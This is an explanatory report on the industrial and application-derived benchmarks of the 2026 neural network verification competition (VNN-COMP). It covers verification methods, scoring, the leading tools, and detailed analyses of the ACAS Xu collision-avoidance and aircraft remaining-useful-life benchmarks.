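# Industrial benchmarks in the neural network verification competition (VNN-COMP) as a measure of readiness

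## How the competition works and which benchmarks come from applications

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) is a yearly contest, first held in 2020, between programs that try to prove or refute stated properties of neural networks. Testing a network checks only the inputs that someone thought to try, while a proof covers every input in a range. This matters to engineers who want to use a network in an aircraft or a power grid, and many of the competition's benchmarks come from such applications. Results on these benchmarks roughly indicate which applications exact verification can now handle.

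The latest edition took place in July 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 13 tools on 30 benchmarks. Each benchmark is a set of related instances, and each instance consists of one network, one property and one time limit.

### What a tool has to prove

A property is a statement that every input in a given set leads to an output in a given set. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, define it for a network N, a set of inputs φ and a set of acceptable outputs ψ:

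for all x: if x is in φ, then N(x) is in ψ.

In the most common example, an image classifier, φ contains every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount ε in each pixel value, and ψ contains the outputs that give the correct label. This is a local property because it concerns only inputs close to one given point, so proving it for one photograph does not guarantee that it holds for another.

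A very small network is enough to show how the proofs work. It has one input x, two hidden neurons and one output y. Each hidden neuron applies the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0:

h₁ = max(0, x)
h₂ = max(0, −x)
y = h₁ + h₂

The property is that y stays below 1.5 for every x between −1 and 1.

The simplest method computes a guaranteed range for each layer from the ranges of the layer before. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. Since 2 is above 1.5, the method fails to prove the property. Its bound is correct but loose, because y could reach 2 only if h₁ and h₂ were both 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

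Splitting the problem at x = 0 gives two cases. When x lies between 0 and 1, −x is never positive, so h₂ is 0 and y lies between 0 and 1. When x lies between −1 and 0, h₁ is 0 and y again lies between 0 and 1. These cases cover every permitted input, and y stays below 1.5 in both, which proves the property.

Bound propagation computes ranges layer by layer. Branch-and-bound splits an undecided problem into smaller cases and bounds each one until all are settled. A tool can split the range of an input or the state of a neuron, which is active if its ReLU passes the value on and inactive if its ReLU returns 0. In this example, both kinds of split produce the same cases.

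The leading tools use tighter bounds than plain intervals. For any z between −1 and 1, max(0, z) lies on or below the line (z + 1)/2. Applying that bound to both neurons gives y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1. The x terms cancel, which proves the property without any split. Methods of this kind, the best known of which is CROWN, carry such linear bounds through the whole network. In larger networks, the gaps between the lines and the true ReLU curves add up, and the tool usually still has to split.

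Bound propagation alone is therefore incomplete, meaning that it can fail to prove a true property however long it runs. A complete (or exact) method always determines correctly whether a property holds, given enough time. Complete verification can use branch-and-bound or a general-purpose solver. According to *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, tools built on bound propagation typically use such a solver to become complete.

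One such approach, mixed integer linear programming (MILP), gives each neuron a switch that can be only 0 or 1. For the first neuron above, with switch a, four inequalities are enough: h₁ ≥ 0, h₁ ≥ x, h₁ ≤ a and h₁ ≤ x + 1 − a. Setting a to 1 forces h₁ to equal x, and setting it to 0 forces h₁ to be 0. The solver then maximizes y. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solving instead uses logic, treating the two states of each neuron as alternatives. When a combination of states leads to a contradiction, the solver records the conflict and skips every later case that contains that combination.

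All these methods can face too many cases to check. Every neuron whose state the bounds don't fix can double the number of cases, so 20 such neurons can give about a million and 300 can give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Tools can finish because good bounds fix the state of most neurons in advance. Brix and colleagues note that the computation branch-and-bound needs grows exponentially with how deeply a problem must be split.

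A verifier is unlikely to be fast on every network. One of the competition's benchmarks, SAT ReLU by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, turns logical formulas of a type called 3-SAT into ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. A counterexample exists exactly when the formula has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every 3-SAT formula quickly. Every known method for solving 3-SAT formulas takes exponential time in the worst case.

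Refuting a property can be much easier, because one input that violates it is enough. If the limit in the example had been 0.5, x = 0.75 would have refuted the property. Many tools therefore begin with a quick search for a counterexample, but failing to find one does not prove the property.

### The property language

The competition gives tools each network in ONNX, a standard file format, and each property in a language called VNN-LIB. A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample. For the small network it would contain three lines:

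```
(assert (>= X0 -1.0))
(assert (<= X0 1.0))
(assert (>= Y0 1.5))
```

If no input satisfies all three lines, the property holds. The result tables therefore use UNSAT (unsatisfiable) when the tool proved the property and SAT (satisfiable) when it found a violation. An instance stays undecided when the tool runs out of time, crashes or returns "unknown".

Version 1.0 of the language restricted what proposers could express. According to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), it had no formal grammar, so tools accepted incompatible variants. It also had no way to state whether a property concerned exact real numbers or the rounded floating-point numbers that computers use. Finally, it allowed for only one network with one input and one output, although some properties, such as monotonicity (a larger input should never give a smaller output), compare two runs of the same network.

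Proposers worked around these limits by changing the network. LinearizeNN, a benchmark on an aircraft taxiing controller, added connections that copy the inputs to the output, because its property relates the two. The power-grid benchmark built sines and cosines into its network because the specification language had none.

Version 2.0, new in 2026, has a formal grammar and number types, and it allows a single property to involve several networks or several copies of one network. All 24 benchmarks in the competition's main track came in both versions. Four others came only in 2.0, and two of those are built on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks.

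### Rules and scoring

Anyone may propose a benchmark. On the VNN-COMP website, the organisers ask proposers for networks, property files and a script that generates instances from a random seed. The seed keeps teams from fitting their tools to the exact instances of the final run, though they may still fit them to the benchmark. The *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) set the deadline for new benchmarks on 8 May and the start of the tool runs on 30 June, which left developers about seven weeks to make adjustments. An engineer with a new network and no expert to help may get worse results from the same tools.

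The proposer of a benchmark sets the time limit for each instance. The rules cap the total for a benchmark at six hours, but the organisers let two benchmarks exceed that. LinearizeNN has 15.0 hours and the power-grid benchmark ml4acopf has 11.5. The average limit across all 3,618 instances is just under two and a half minutes. Individual limits range from 20 seconds for a sentence classifier to an hour for each of six instances in a benchmark named after Collins Aerospace, an American aviation supplier.

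The organisers run every tool themselves on rented Amazon machines of equal cost. Teams choose either a machine with many processor cores or one of two types with a graphics processor (GPU). In 2026, 10 of the 13 tools ran on the newer GPU machine, which has 32 virtual cores and 24 gigabytes of GPU memory. The organisers allow for each tool's start-up time before applying the time limit.

A correct answer earns 10 points, whether it is a proof or a counterexample. A wrong answer loses 150 points, up from 100 in 2022, so one mistake cancels 15 correct answers. An undecided instance earns nothing, and speed earns no bonus. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply an input that breaks the property, and the organisers run that input through the network.

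Tool teams vote on the benchmarks. Benchmarks supported by at least half of the teams form the regular track, and the others with at least one vote form the extended track. The 2026 regular track has 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and the extended track has six with 245 instances.

The official score for a benchmark differs from the solve rate, which is the share of instances that a tool proves or shows to be violated within the time limit. The organisers calculate the score by dividing a tool's points by those of the best tool on that benchmark and multiplying by 100. The best tool therefore scores 100 even if it leaves many instances undecided. On Challenging Certified Training, a benchmark of hard image classifiers, the winning tool decided 38 of 60 instances (63.3%) and scored 100.0. Wrong answers can also push a tool's score below its solve rate. SuperSimple decided 65 of the 100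 instances of SAT ReLU correctly but gave 14 wrong answers, so its total was −1,450 points, which counts as a score of 0.

Scores also weight all benchmarks equally, so a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080. That is reasonable for ranking tools, but the solve rate is a better measure of whether verification is ready for an application.

### The leading tools

α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, came first in 2026 and decided 3,164 of the 3,373 regular-track instances. It computes linear bounds on a GPU, adjusts the slopes of the lines to tighten them, and applies branch-and-bound where the bounds fall short. For smaller networks it also uses MILP. The team began work in 2020, and by the account of the University of Illinois in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification* it went on to win four years in a row.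 First place in 2025, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, record, and again in 2026 extended the run to every edition that has had a winner.

Vibecheck came second with 3,108 instances and no wrong answers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines most of the methods described above with a GPU branch-and-bound solver that its developers call "(maybe new)". Bak is an experienced specialist who helps to run the competition and wrote an earlier verifier, nnenum, which came eleventh in 2026. Vibecheck's success against every established tool but one suggests that a specialist with a coding agent can now build a strong verifier quickly. It also makes independent checks on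 such tools more pressing. A longer-term goal, according to Ladner and colleagues, is to require tools to output a proof with every UNSAT answer.

PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, came third with 2,679 instances. It represents the possible values in a network as zonotopes, geometric shapes that record how those values depend on one another. Kaulen and colleagues describe it as complete for ReLU networks. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, came fourth with 2,637. It follows the SMT approach and, unusually, runs without tuning for particular benchmarks, but it gave 94 wrong answers.

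SuperSimple, an entry written by Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, is a deliberately basic tool that searches for a counterexample, tries linear bounds and then stops, without splitting. It decided 1,551 regular-track instances, or 46%. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Simple attacks can therefore find most violations in the competition, but most proofs need more sophisticated methods.

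### Sorting the 30 benchmarks

Nineteen of the 30 benchmarks take their network or property from a named application. Seven use standard image datasets, and four exist to test the verifiers. The table gives the number of instances in brackets.

| Group | Benchmarks | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| **Application-derived** | | **2,376** |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | ACAS Xu (186), isomorphic ACAS Xu (50), monotonic ACAS Xu (50) | 286 |
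| Aircraft maintenance | Collins RUL CNN (62) | 62 |
| Computer systems | NN4Sys (194) | 194 |
| Power grids | ml4acopf (69) | 69 |
| Controllers | LSNC-ReLU (80), LinearizeNN (60), adaptive cruise control (50), cersyve (12) | 202 |
| Malware, text and speech | safeNLP (1,080), MalBeWare (150), Smart Turn (50) | 1,280 |
| Camera vision | MetaRoom (100), YOLO (72), traffic signs (45), CCTSDB-YOLO (39), cGAN (21), Collins Aerospace (6) | 283 |
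| **Standard image classifiers** | CIFAR-100 (200), TinyImageNet (200), ViT (200), CORA (180), distribution shift (72), Challenging Certified Training (60), VGGNet16 (18) | **930** |
| **Synthetic or tool tests** | ReluSplitter (120), SAT ReLU (100), SoundnessBench (60), TLL Verify Bench (32) | **312** |

Application-derived benchmarks supply about two thirds of all instances, but 45% of those instances come from safeNLP alone. Any total over application instances therefore largely reflects safeNLP's two small sentence classifiers.

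Several placements are debatable. cGAN uses networks that generate pictures of a car at a chosen distance ahead, and its property covers both the generator and the network that evaluates its pictures, a combination quite unlike anything a car would carry. MetaRoom comes from indoor robotics but amounts to image classification under tiny camera movements. YOLO is an object detector not tied to a particular deployment. Without these three the count falls to 16, and three of those derive from ACAS Xu. Two of the benchmarks left out of the count are also debatable. The distribution-shift benchmark aims at realistic changes to images but applies them to handwritten digits, and ReluSplitter is built partly from ACAS Xu problems, modified to make them harder.

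Companies have contributed very few benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues name a company as proposer for only one, the aircraft-maintenance set from Collins Aerospace. Their report does not describe seven benchmarks, all in the application group, and one of these also has Collins Aerospace in its name. Nearly all the other named proposers work at universities, though Los Alamos National Laboratory shares credit for the power-grid benchmark.

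Teams that also entered a tool in 2026 contributed 13 of the 23 benchmarks that have a description, and the α,β-CROWN team alone contributed seven of those 13. These teams know what makes a problem hard for a verifier, and their benchmarks have pushed the field towards larger and more varied networks. They are less likely to know what an airline or a grid operator needs a verifier to prove.

The mix of benchmarks was much narrower at the start. The 2020 edition had five, four on standard image data and one on ACAS Xu. The competition added a benchmark on database indexing in 2021 and one on estimating database query sizes in 2022. Over those three years, the largest network grew from 855,600 parameters to 138 million. By 2025, the competition had 25 benchmarks in its two tracks.

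### Three questions about readiness

The solve rate measures how many instances the tools decide within the proposer's time limit, which often reflects the competition's budget more than any engineering schedule. ACAS Xu instances get 116 seconds because 186 of them have to fit into six hours, whereas a manufacturer could let a proof run for a week. Proposers also choose how hard their instances are. For the ViT benchmark, the α,β-CROWN team removed images on which an attack succeeded and images that simple bounds were enough to verify. Brix and colleagues advise all proposers to avoid tasks that either no tool or every tool can solve. A low solve rate can therefore result from selection, and two domains with different rates may not differ much in real difficulty.

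The properties in a benchmark may not be the ones the application needs. A proof about small changes to 50 recorded inputs gives a much weaker guarantee than a proof about every state a machine can reach. Proposers have also simplified networks to suit the tools. A learned database index normally consists of several networks arranged in a tree, where the first network's output determines which network runs next. The NN4Sys team replaced the tree with one larger network because tools could not handle this selection step. The YOLO team replaced the main part of its detector with a much smaller one.

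A verifier's answer may not hold for the deployed system, because many verifiers reason as if the network computed with exact real numbers, while the deployed program rounds at every step. Roy and colleagues regard this as a gap in soundness, meaning that a tool could report a property as proved when it is false for the running program. In VNN-LIB 2.0, whoever writes a property must now explicitly permit real-number reasoning. PyRAT accounts for rounding, but only in calculations on an ordinary processor. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) argues that existing network verifiers cannot certify the absence of faults in the software that implements a network. Roy and colleagues also point out that when proposers combine several models to fit the old VNN-LIB language, the file that a tool verifies is no longer the one that runs in the product.

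A network is also only one part of a machine. When a network controls a vehicle, its output changes the vehicle's state, which changes the network's next input. A proof about a single pass through the network does not cover this feedback loop unless the benchmark's proposer has built the vehicle's dynamics into the model. Another yearly competition, ARCH-COMP, has a category for such closed-loop systems.

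## Aircraft collision avoidance: ACAS Xu

Large commercial aircraft must carry TCAS, a system that helps pilots avoid mid-air collisions. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has been developing a newer family of systems, ACAS X, which includes ACAS Xu for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu advises the aircraft whether to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, is nearby. Its designers computed the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the table needs more than 2 gigabytes, a worrying amount for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to imitate the table in less than 3 megabytes. The FAA was exploring this option in 2018, according to *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, published that year.

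ACAS Xu describes an encounter with seven variables. Five are inputs to a neural network: the distance to the intruder, the angle to it, its heading relative to the aircraft's own, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The other two, the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, determine which network runs. There are five options for the previous advice and nine values for the time, so there are 45 networks. Network 3,3, for example, runs when the previous advice was a weak right turn and 5 seconds remain.

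Each network has 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. It scores five possible advisories, and the system selects the one with the lowest score. The advisories are "clear of conflict" (no turn needed) and a left or right turn that is either weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second).

Earlier certification work on such systems included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues thought this was not enough for the networks, because a fault could lie between the simulated points.

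### The ten properties

The competition uses the ten properties from the 2017 work. It checks the first four on all 45 networks and each of the other six on a single network, which gives 186 instances.

| Property | Situation | Requirement | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Score for clear of conflict is at most 1,500 | All |
| 2 | Same as property 1 | Clear of conflict is not the worst option | All |
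| 3 | Intruder close ahead, flying towards the aircraft | Advice is not clear of conflict | All |
| 4 | Intruder close ahead, flying away more slowly | Advice is not clear of conflict | All |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | 1,1 |
| 6 | Intruder far away | Clear of conflict | 1,1 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | 1,9 |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advice weak left | Clear of conflict or weak left | 2,9 |
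| 9 | Intruder near, previous advice weak right | Strong left | 3,3 |
| 10 | Intruder far away | Clear of conflict | 4,5 |

Property 3 covers encounters in which the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead. The intruder's relative heading is at least 3.10 radians, which is within 2.4 degrees of head-on. The aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more. A counterexample is any input in these ranges for which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score.

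To rule out a clear-of-conflict advisory, the tool has to prove that some other advisory scores lower at every point in the region. That advisory can vary from point to point. For example, a left turn may score lower in one part of the region and a right turn in another. The tool can compute an upper bound on each turn's score minus the clear-of-conflict score. If one of these bounds is below zero for the whole region, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the tool can halve the range of one input and try again on each half. On network 1,1, α,β-CROWN completed the proof in 2.17 seconds.

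A proof of Property 3 guarantees little about the flight itself. At those speeds the aircraft close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. A strong turn would move an aircraft only about 22 feet sideways in that time. Property 3 rules out an absurd answer at the last moment, but a network could satisfy it and still warn far too late.

A violation also needs interpretation. Of the 47 violations in 2026, 39 concern property 2. Reluplex had already found most of these, and Katz and colleagues report that the networks' tendency to repeat the previous advice, even when the intruder is far away, turned out to be acceptable. This tendency doesn't explain five of the 39, which occur on networks whose previous advice was already "clear of conflict". The 2017 tests of property 2 left out those networks.

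Six more violations concern properties 3 and 4 on networks 1,7 to 1,9, which the 2017 tests also left out. On these networks, at least 60 seconds remain before the aircraft lose vertical separation, so "clear of conflict" may well be the right advice. The counterexample to property 8 revealed a real error, because the network's output differed from the lookup table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The last violation is of property 7.

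### From ten days to five minutes

Reluplex, the tool that Katz and colleagues built for these networks, extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. It lets a neuron's output break the ReLU rule temporarily, then repairs these violations one by one. If it has to repair the same neuron five times, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive. After it had split about 10% of the neurons, the bounds often determined whether each of the others was active or inactive.

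General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex at the time. In a test of eight simple queries about two of the networks, with a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved all eight, the optimization solver Gurobi solved three, and the SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none.

The table compares Reluplex with PyRAT, one of the three tools that decided every instance in 2026. For properties 1 to 4, the times are averages per decided network.

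| Property | Reluplex result, 2017 | Reluplex time | Result in 2026 | PyRAT time, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 proved, 4 unfinished | 2.7 hours | 45 proved | 1.6 s |
| 2 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 38 minutes | 6 proved, 39 violated | 2.2 s |
| 3 | 42 proved | 11 minutes | 42 proved, 3 violated | 1.2 s |
| 4 | 42 proved | 5 minutes | 42 proved, 3 violated | 1.1 s |
| 5 | Proved | 5.4 hours | Proved | 3.2 s |
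| 6 | Proved | 50 hours | Proved | 10.3 s |
| 7 | Unfinished | – | Violated | 1.8 s |
| 8 | Violated | 11 hours | Violated | 1.4 s |
| 9 | Proved | 28 hours | Proved | 2.1 s |
| 10 | Proved | 5.5 hours | Proved | 1.6 s |

Reluplex needed about ten days in total for the 166 instances it decided, and PyRAT needed about five minutes for all 186. Some of the gap comes from PyRAT running on the competition's newer GPU machine, but hardware alone is unlikely to explain the factor of 47,000 on property 9.

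Even the older tools found some violations quickly. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2020) compares how long three tools took to check property 3 on network 1,7, which violates the property. On a single processor core, Reluplex took 2.15 seconds, its successor Marabou took 0.70 seconds and RPM took 0.01 seconds. RPM can stop at the first violation, whereas earlier exact methods of its type had to work through the whole network before giving any answer.

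The old and new results disagree only on property 2. Reluplex reported it as violated on 35 of the 36 networks it checked. The 2026 tools found violations on 34 of those networks, and at least five tools proved the property on each of the other two, 3,3 and 4,2. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic, which Katz and colleagues warned did not guarantee soundness, so one of its counterexamples may have been false. Another possible cause is a small difference between the original input ranges and those in the competition's files.

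In 2026 PyRAT, Vibecheck and α,β-CROWN each decided all 186 instances, proving the property in 139 and finding violations in 47. The median time was 1.18 seconds for PyRAT, about 1.5 for α,β-CROWN and 3.24 for Vibecheck, far below the 116-second limit. These times exclude start-up, which took between 1.7 and 7.5 seconds. Six other tools decided more than 95% of the instances. SuperSimple decided 49.5% without splitting, so about half the benchmark needs no branch-and-bound.

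The hardest instances were those where tools had to prove that a property holds. Proving property 2 on network 3,3 took α,β-CROWN 12.9 seconds, PyRAT 13.1 and Vibecheck 18.1, and only two other tools succeeded. PyRAT's longest time was 25.4 seconds, for the same property on network 4,2. Since 39 of the 45 networks violate property 2, the other six may satisfy it only narrowly, which would force a tool to split the problem many times. Only five tools proved property 6 on network 1,1.

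Developers have had years to tune their tools to this benchmark. The competition can't use a random seed to vary it, because the 186 instances already include every combination of network and property that the competition checks. The ReluSplitter benchmark offers a partial check on such tuning. Its rewritten networks compute the same function as the originals but have fewer neurons that bounds can show are always active or always inactive. PyRAT fell to 78.3% on this benchmark, but α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still decided all 120 instances, so at least the top two tools don't seem to depend on the exact form of the original networks.

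### Comparing two networks

Two new benchmarks in 2026 reuse the ACAS Xu networks for properties that VNN-LIB 2.0 made possible. Each has 50 instances with a limit of about 100 seconds. Ladner and colleagues do not define either benchmark, but the names and the new language indicate what each involves.

In VNN-LIB 2.0, a property can declare one network "isomorphic to" another, which normally means they have the same structure but may have different weights. A natural property for such a pair is that both give nearly the same scores for every input in a region. An engineer might want to prove this after retraining a network to fix an error like the one property 8 exposed.

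Comparing two networks this way is harder than checking one. If each network's score for clear of conflict lies between 100 and 900 over some region, those ranges alone show only that the scores differ by at most 800, even if the networks are identical. To get a tighter bound, the tool has to track how both scores depend on the same input, across 600 neurons instead of 300. In 2017, Katz and colleagues tried to prove that small input changes never alter the scores much anywhere in the input space, which similarly required two copies of the network. They succeeded only on small networks.

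Roy and colleagues point out that the old practice of merging networks into one file kept tools from sharing bounds between copies of the same network.

Only four tools decided any of the isomorphic instances:

| Tool | Proved | Violated | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 46 | 4 | 50 (100%) |
| PyRAT | 40 | 0 | 40 (80%) |
| Vibecheck | 34 | 4 | 38 (76%) |
| CORA | 28 | 4 | 32 (64%) |

Three tools have the maximum score on the original benchmark, but an engineer who needs to compare two versions of a network currently depends on one tool, and no other tool confirms all of its answers.

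The monotonic set presumably compares two runs of one network to check that a score moves in only one direction as an input increases. All 50 instances are violated. Four tools found every violation and CORA found 47. These results show that tools can refute such properties on these networks, but give no evidence that they could prove one. The violations also do not establish a fault in the networks, since good collision advice need not change in one direction as an angle or a speed increases.

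### What the properties leave out

Checking a network of this size is now routine engineering work. Since its R2026a release, the software company MathWorks has included the benchmark as a worked example, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, in a series on verifying and deploying the networks.

The properties are also stronger than most in the competition because they cover regions described in physical terms, such as all cases where the intruder is distant and much slower, rather than only the neighborhood of a particular input. The networks have just five inputs, so it is practical for tools to split these regions finely.

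Those regions are still a tiny part of the input space. Property 7 covers all of it, including distances up to 60,760 feet, every angle and every permitted speed. Properties 1 and 2 cover the same 0.02% of that volume, and property 3 covers about one part in 40 million. Property 4 fixes the relative heading at exactly zero, so its region has no volume. For the 40 networks that have only these four properties, more than 99.9% of the input space has no requirement. Volume is a crude measure because some encounters matter far more than others, but a perfect score clearly doesn't mean that anyone has checked the networks across the whole input space. Property 7, the only one that covers the full space, is violated, so the benchmark can't show whether tools could prove a true property of that size.

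Better coverage is possible. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* reports a search for regions where the advice should be uniform, followed by checks with Reluplex. The checks proved 125 regions safe against every wrong advisory and another 52 against particular ones. Someone still has to decide what the right advice is in each region, however fast the verifier is.

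The networks are early research prototypes. The benchmark treats each one separately, but in flight each advisory also determines which network runs next. The ten properties, even combined, do not cover this feedback loop. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) notes that there was no proof that the controller prevents a collision from every starting position.

Researchers have also studied complete encounters, with mixed results. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) verified two systems inspired by early versions of ACAS X, which were simplified because some of the real ones were not public. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analysed 45 networks of the same design as those in the competition, together with the motion of the aircraft, and found the system unsafe.

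## Aircraft maintenance: predicting remaining useful life

In 2022 Collins Aerospace submitted a benchmark of networks that estimate remaining useful life, which is how long an aircraft component will last before it needs repair or replacement. Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, give bearings as an example. The networks have between 400 and 800 inputs, while the ACAS Xu networks have only five.

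Airlines service many parts at fixed intervals, whatever their condition. A good estimate of a part's remaining useful life would let them leave a healthy bearing in place for longer and plan ahead to replace a worn one. Errors in either direction cost money, but overestimates are also dangerous.

The three networks in the benchmark have between 60,000 and 262,000 parameters. Each takes as input a window of recent measurements from several sensors at successive moments. A window with 20 measurements at each of 20 moments, for example, would require 400 inputs. Convolutional layers apply the same small set of weights at each position in the window, so they can detect a pattern wherever it occurs. Fully connected layers then combine the results into one number, the estimated remaining life.

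An estimate of remaining life is nearly always a little off, unlike a classifier's answer, which is either right or wrong. An engineer therefore has to decide how much error is acceptable before a verification tool has a property to prove.

### Three types of property

Collins proposed three types of property in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), and the 2026 edition still uses them.

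| Type | Permitted inputs | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | A recorded window in which 2 to 16 inputs change by 5% to 40% | The estimate stays close to the original |
| Monotonicity | A recorded window with readings shifted in one direction by 5% to 20% | The estimate does not move the wrong way |
| If-then | Any window whose readings lie in stated ranges | The estimate lies in an expected range |

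For a network N and a recorded window x, a robustness property has this form:

for all x′: if x′ differs from x only in the chosen inputs, and by at most δ in each, then |N(x′) − N(x)| ≤ ε.

Here δ is the permitted change in an input, and ε is the largest acceptable change in the estimate. A script picks the windows at random from the test data, using the competition's seed.

Robustness and monotonicity are both local properties. If-then properties are closer to those of ACAS Xu because an engineer chooses the input region directly. For example, an if-then property might require the network to estimate a short remaining life whenever all the vibration readings are high. Collins supplied several if-then properties, with wider ranges for the harder ones.

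The robustness properties are smaller problems than the size of the networks suggests. Ladner and colleagues list the benchmark's effective input dimension as 400 to 800, but a robustness property lets at most 16 inputs vary, which is at most 4% of them. Such a property could cover noise in a few readings, but not a fault that disturbs every sensor at once.

Proving robustness and monotonicity also does not show that a network is accurate. A network that predicted 100 hours for every window would satisfy both properties but be useless, and only the if-then properties could rule it out.

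### A monotonicity property worked through

Suppose three of a network's inputs are vibration levels at successive moments, recorded as 2.0, 2.1 and 2.3, and the network estimates 120 hours of remaining life. A worn bearing tends to vibrate more, so higher vibration should never lengthen the estimate. With a shift of 10%, the property covers increases in the three values up to 2.2, 2.31 and 2.53, with all other inputs fixed. The tool has to prove that the estimate never exceeds 120 hours in that region.

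If the bounds settle which neurons are active, the network is an exact linear function of the three readings. It might be this one:

N = 120 − 30(v₁ − 2.0) − 20(v₂ − 2.1) + 5(v₃ − 2.3)

The first two terms lower the estimate as vibration rises, but the third raises it. The estimate is therefore highest when v₁ and v₂ keep their recorded values and v₃ rises to 2.53. This gives 120 + 5 × 0.23 = 121.15 hours, which violates the property. If the last coefficient were −5, the maximum would be 120 hours, at the recorded window, and the property would hold.

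An engineer would still have to decide whether the violation matters. If all three readings rise by 10% together, the estimate falls to 110.95 hours, as it should. The counterexample raises only the last reading, a combination that ordinary wear might never produce. But a sudden jump in that reading might be the first sign of damage. A property file that gives each reading its own range includes both cases.

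The recorded window always lies on the edge of the region and gives exactly 120 hours. If a tool's upper bound is at all loose near that point, the bound exceeds 120 and the proof fails. Splitting the region helps only once the pieces are small enough that the neurons' states are fixed within each piece. A proposer can make the task easier by raising the limit slightly, for example to 120.1 hours.

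This property is also weaker than full monotonicity, because it compares every shifted window with the same number. The estimate could drop to 90 hours after a 5% shift and climb back to 115 after a 10% shift without violating the property. A tool would have to compare two runs of the network to rule that out, and VNN-LIB 1.0 did not directly allow such comparisons.

### Seven perfect scores

In 2026, seven tools decided all 62 instances, proving 45 and finding violations in 17. CORA proved the same 45 but found no violations. SobolBox, which relies on sampling inputs, found all 17 violations but proved only one instance.

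Under the six-hour cap, the average time limit for these 62 instances is at most 348 seconds. Individual limits vary, and at least one must be higher than this average because SobolBox took 994 seconds on its one proof. The table compares the average limit with the times on the last 32 instances (22 proofs and 10 violations).

| Tool | Average time | Time allowed ÷ time used |
|---|---|---|
| PyRAT | 0.4 s | about 870 |
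| nnenum | 0.6 s | about 560 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0.8 s | about 450 |
| Vibecheck | 1.0 s | about 355 |
| N2V | 1.0 s | about 350 |
| NeuralSAT | 7.7 s | about 45 |
| NNV | 8.1 s | about 43 |

NNV, the slowest of the seven tools, took at most 12.9 seconds on any of these instances. nnenum ran on a machine without a graphics processor but finished faster than five tools that used one.

The times also suggest that most of the proofs needed little or no splitting. Vibecheck's 22 proofs each took between 0.87 and 0.94 seconds. Branch-and-bound normally produces a much wider spread of times, because some problems split into far more cases than others. NeuralSAT took about 11 seconds on nearly every proof, but about as long on the easiest ACAS Xu proofs, so most of that time is probably fixed overhead.

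One proof was harder for some tools. It took SobolBox 994 seconds and CORA 20.1 seconds, while CORA's other proofs in this group took 0.41 seconds each. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each finished this proof in under a second.

This benchmark is now too easy to separate the leading tools, and it gives little idea of how much harder a problem they could handle. Each further level of splitting can double the number of cases, so even a factor of 355 in spare time would allow only about eight more levels. The competition has not tested whether freeing 100 inputs instead of 16 would use up that time immediately or leave the bounds tight enough to avoid splitting. Kaulen and colleagues describe the same property types and monotonic shifts in 2025, so developers have also had several years to adapt their tools.

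A tool could get much more out of the spare time by checking additional properties of the same kind. At one second each, it could check 86,400 in a day, enough to cover every window in a fairly large test set.

The 17 violations matter as much as the proofs because they mean that more than a quarter of the stated requirements are false for these networks. In the last 32 instances, PyRAT found most of the violations it reported in less than 0.15 seconds. Ladner and colleagues do not sort the violations by property type, so it is unclear whether the networks are oversensitive to noise, respond to wear in the wrong direction or give estimates outside the expected range. A manufacturer would have to examine each violation and retrain the network, relax the requirement or show that the input that causes it cannot occur.

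### From test points to the whole range of inputs

Kirov, Rollini and colleagues at Collins wanted more than local results, so in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (2024) they began with global requirements. Global stability, for example, means that a small change in the input causes only a small change in the estimate, anywhere in the input space. They wrote stability and monotonicity as mathematical properties and encoded them as linear constraints for an existing verifier.

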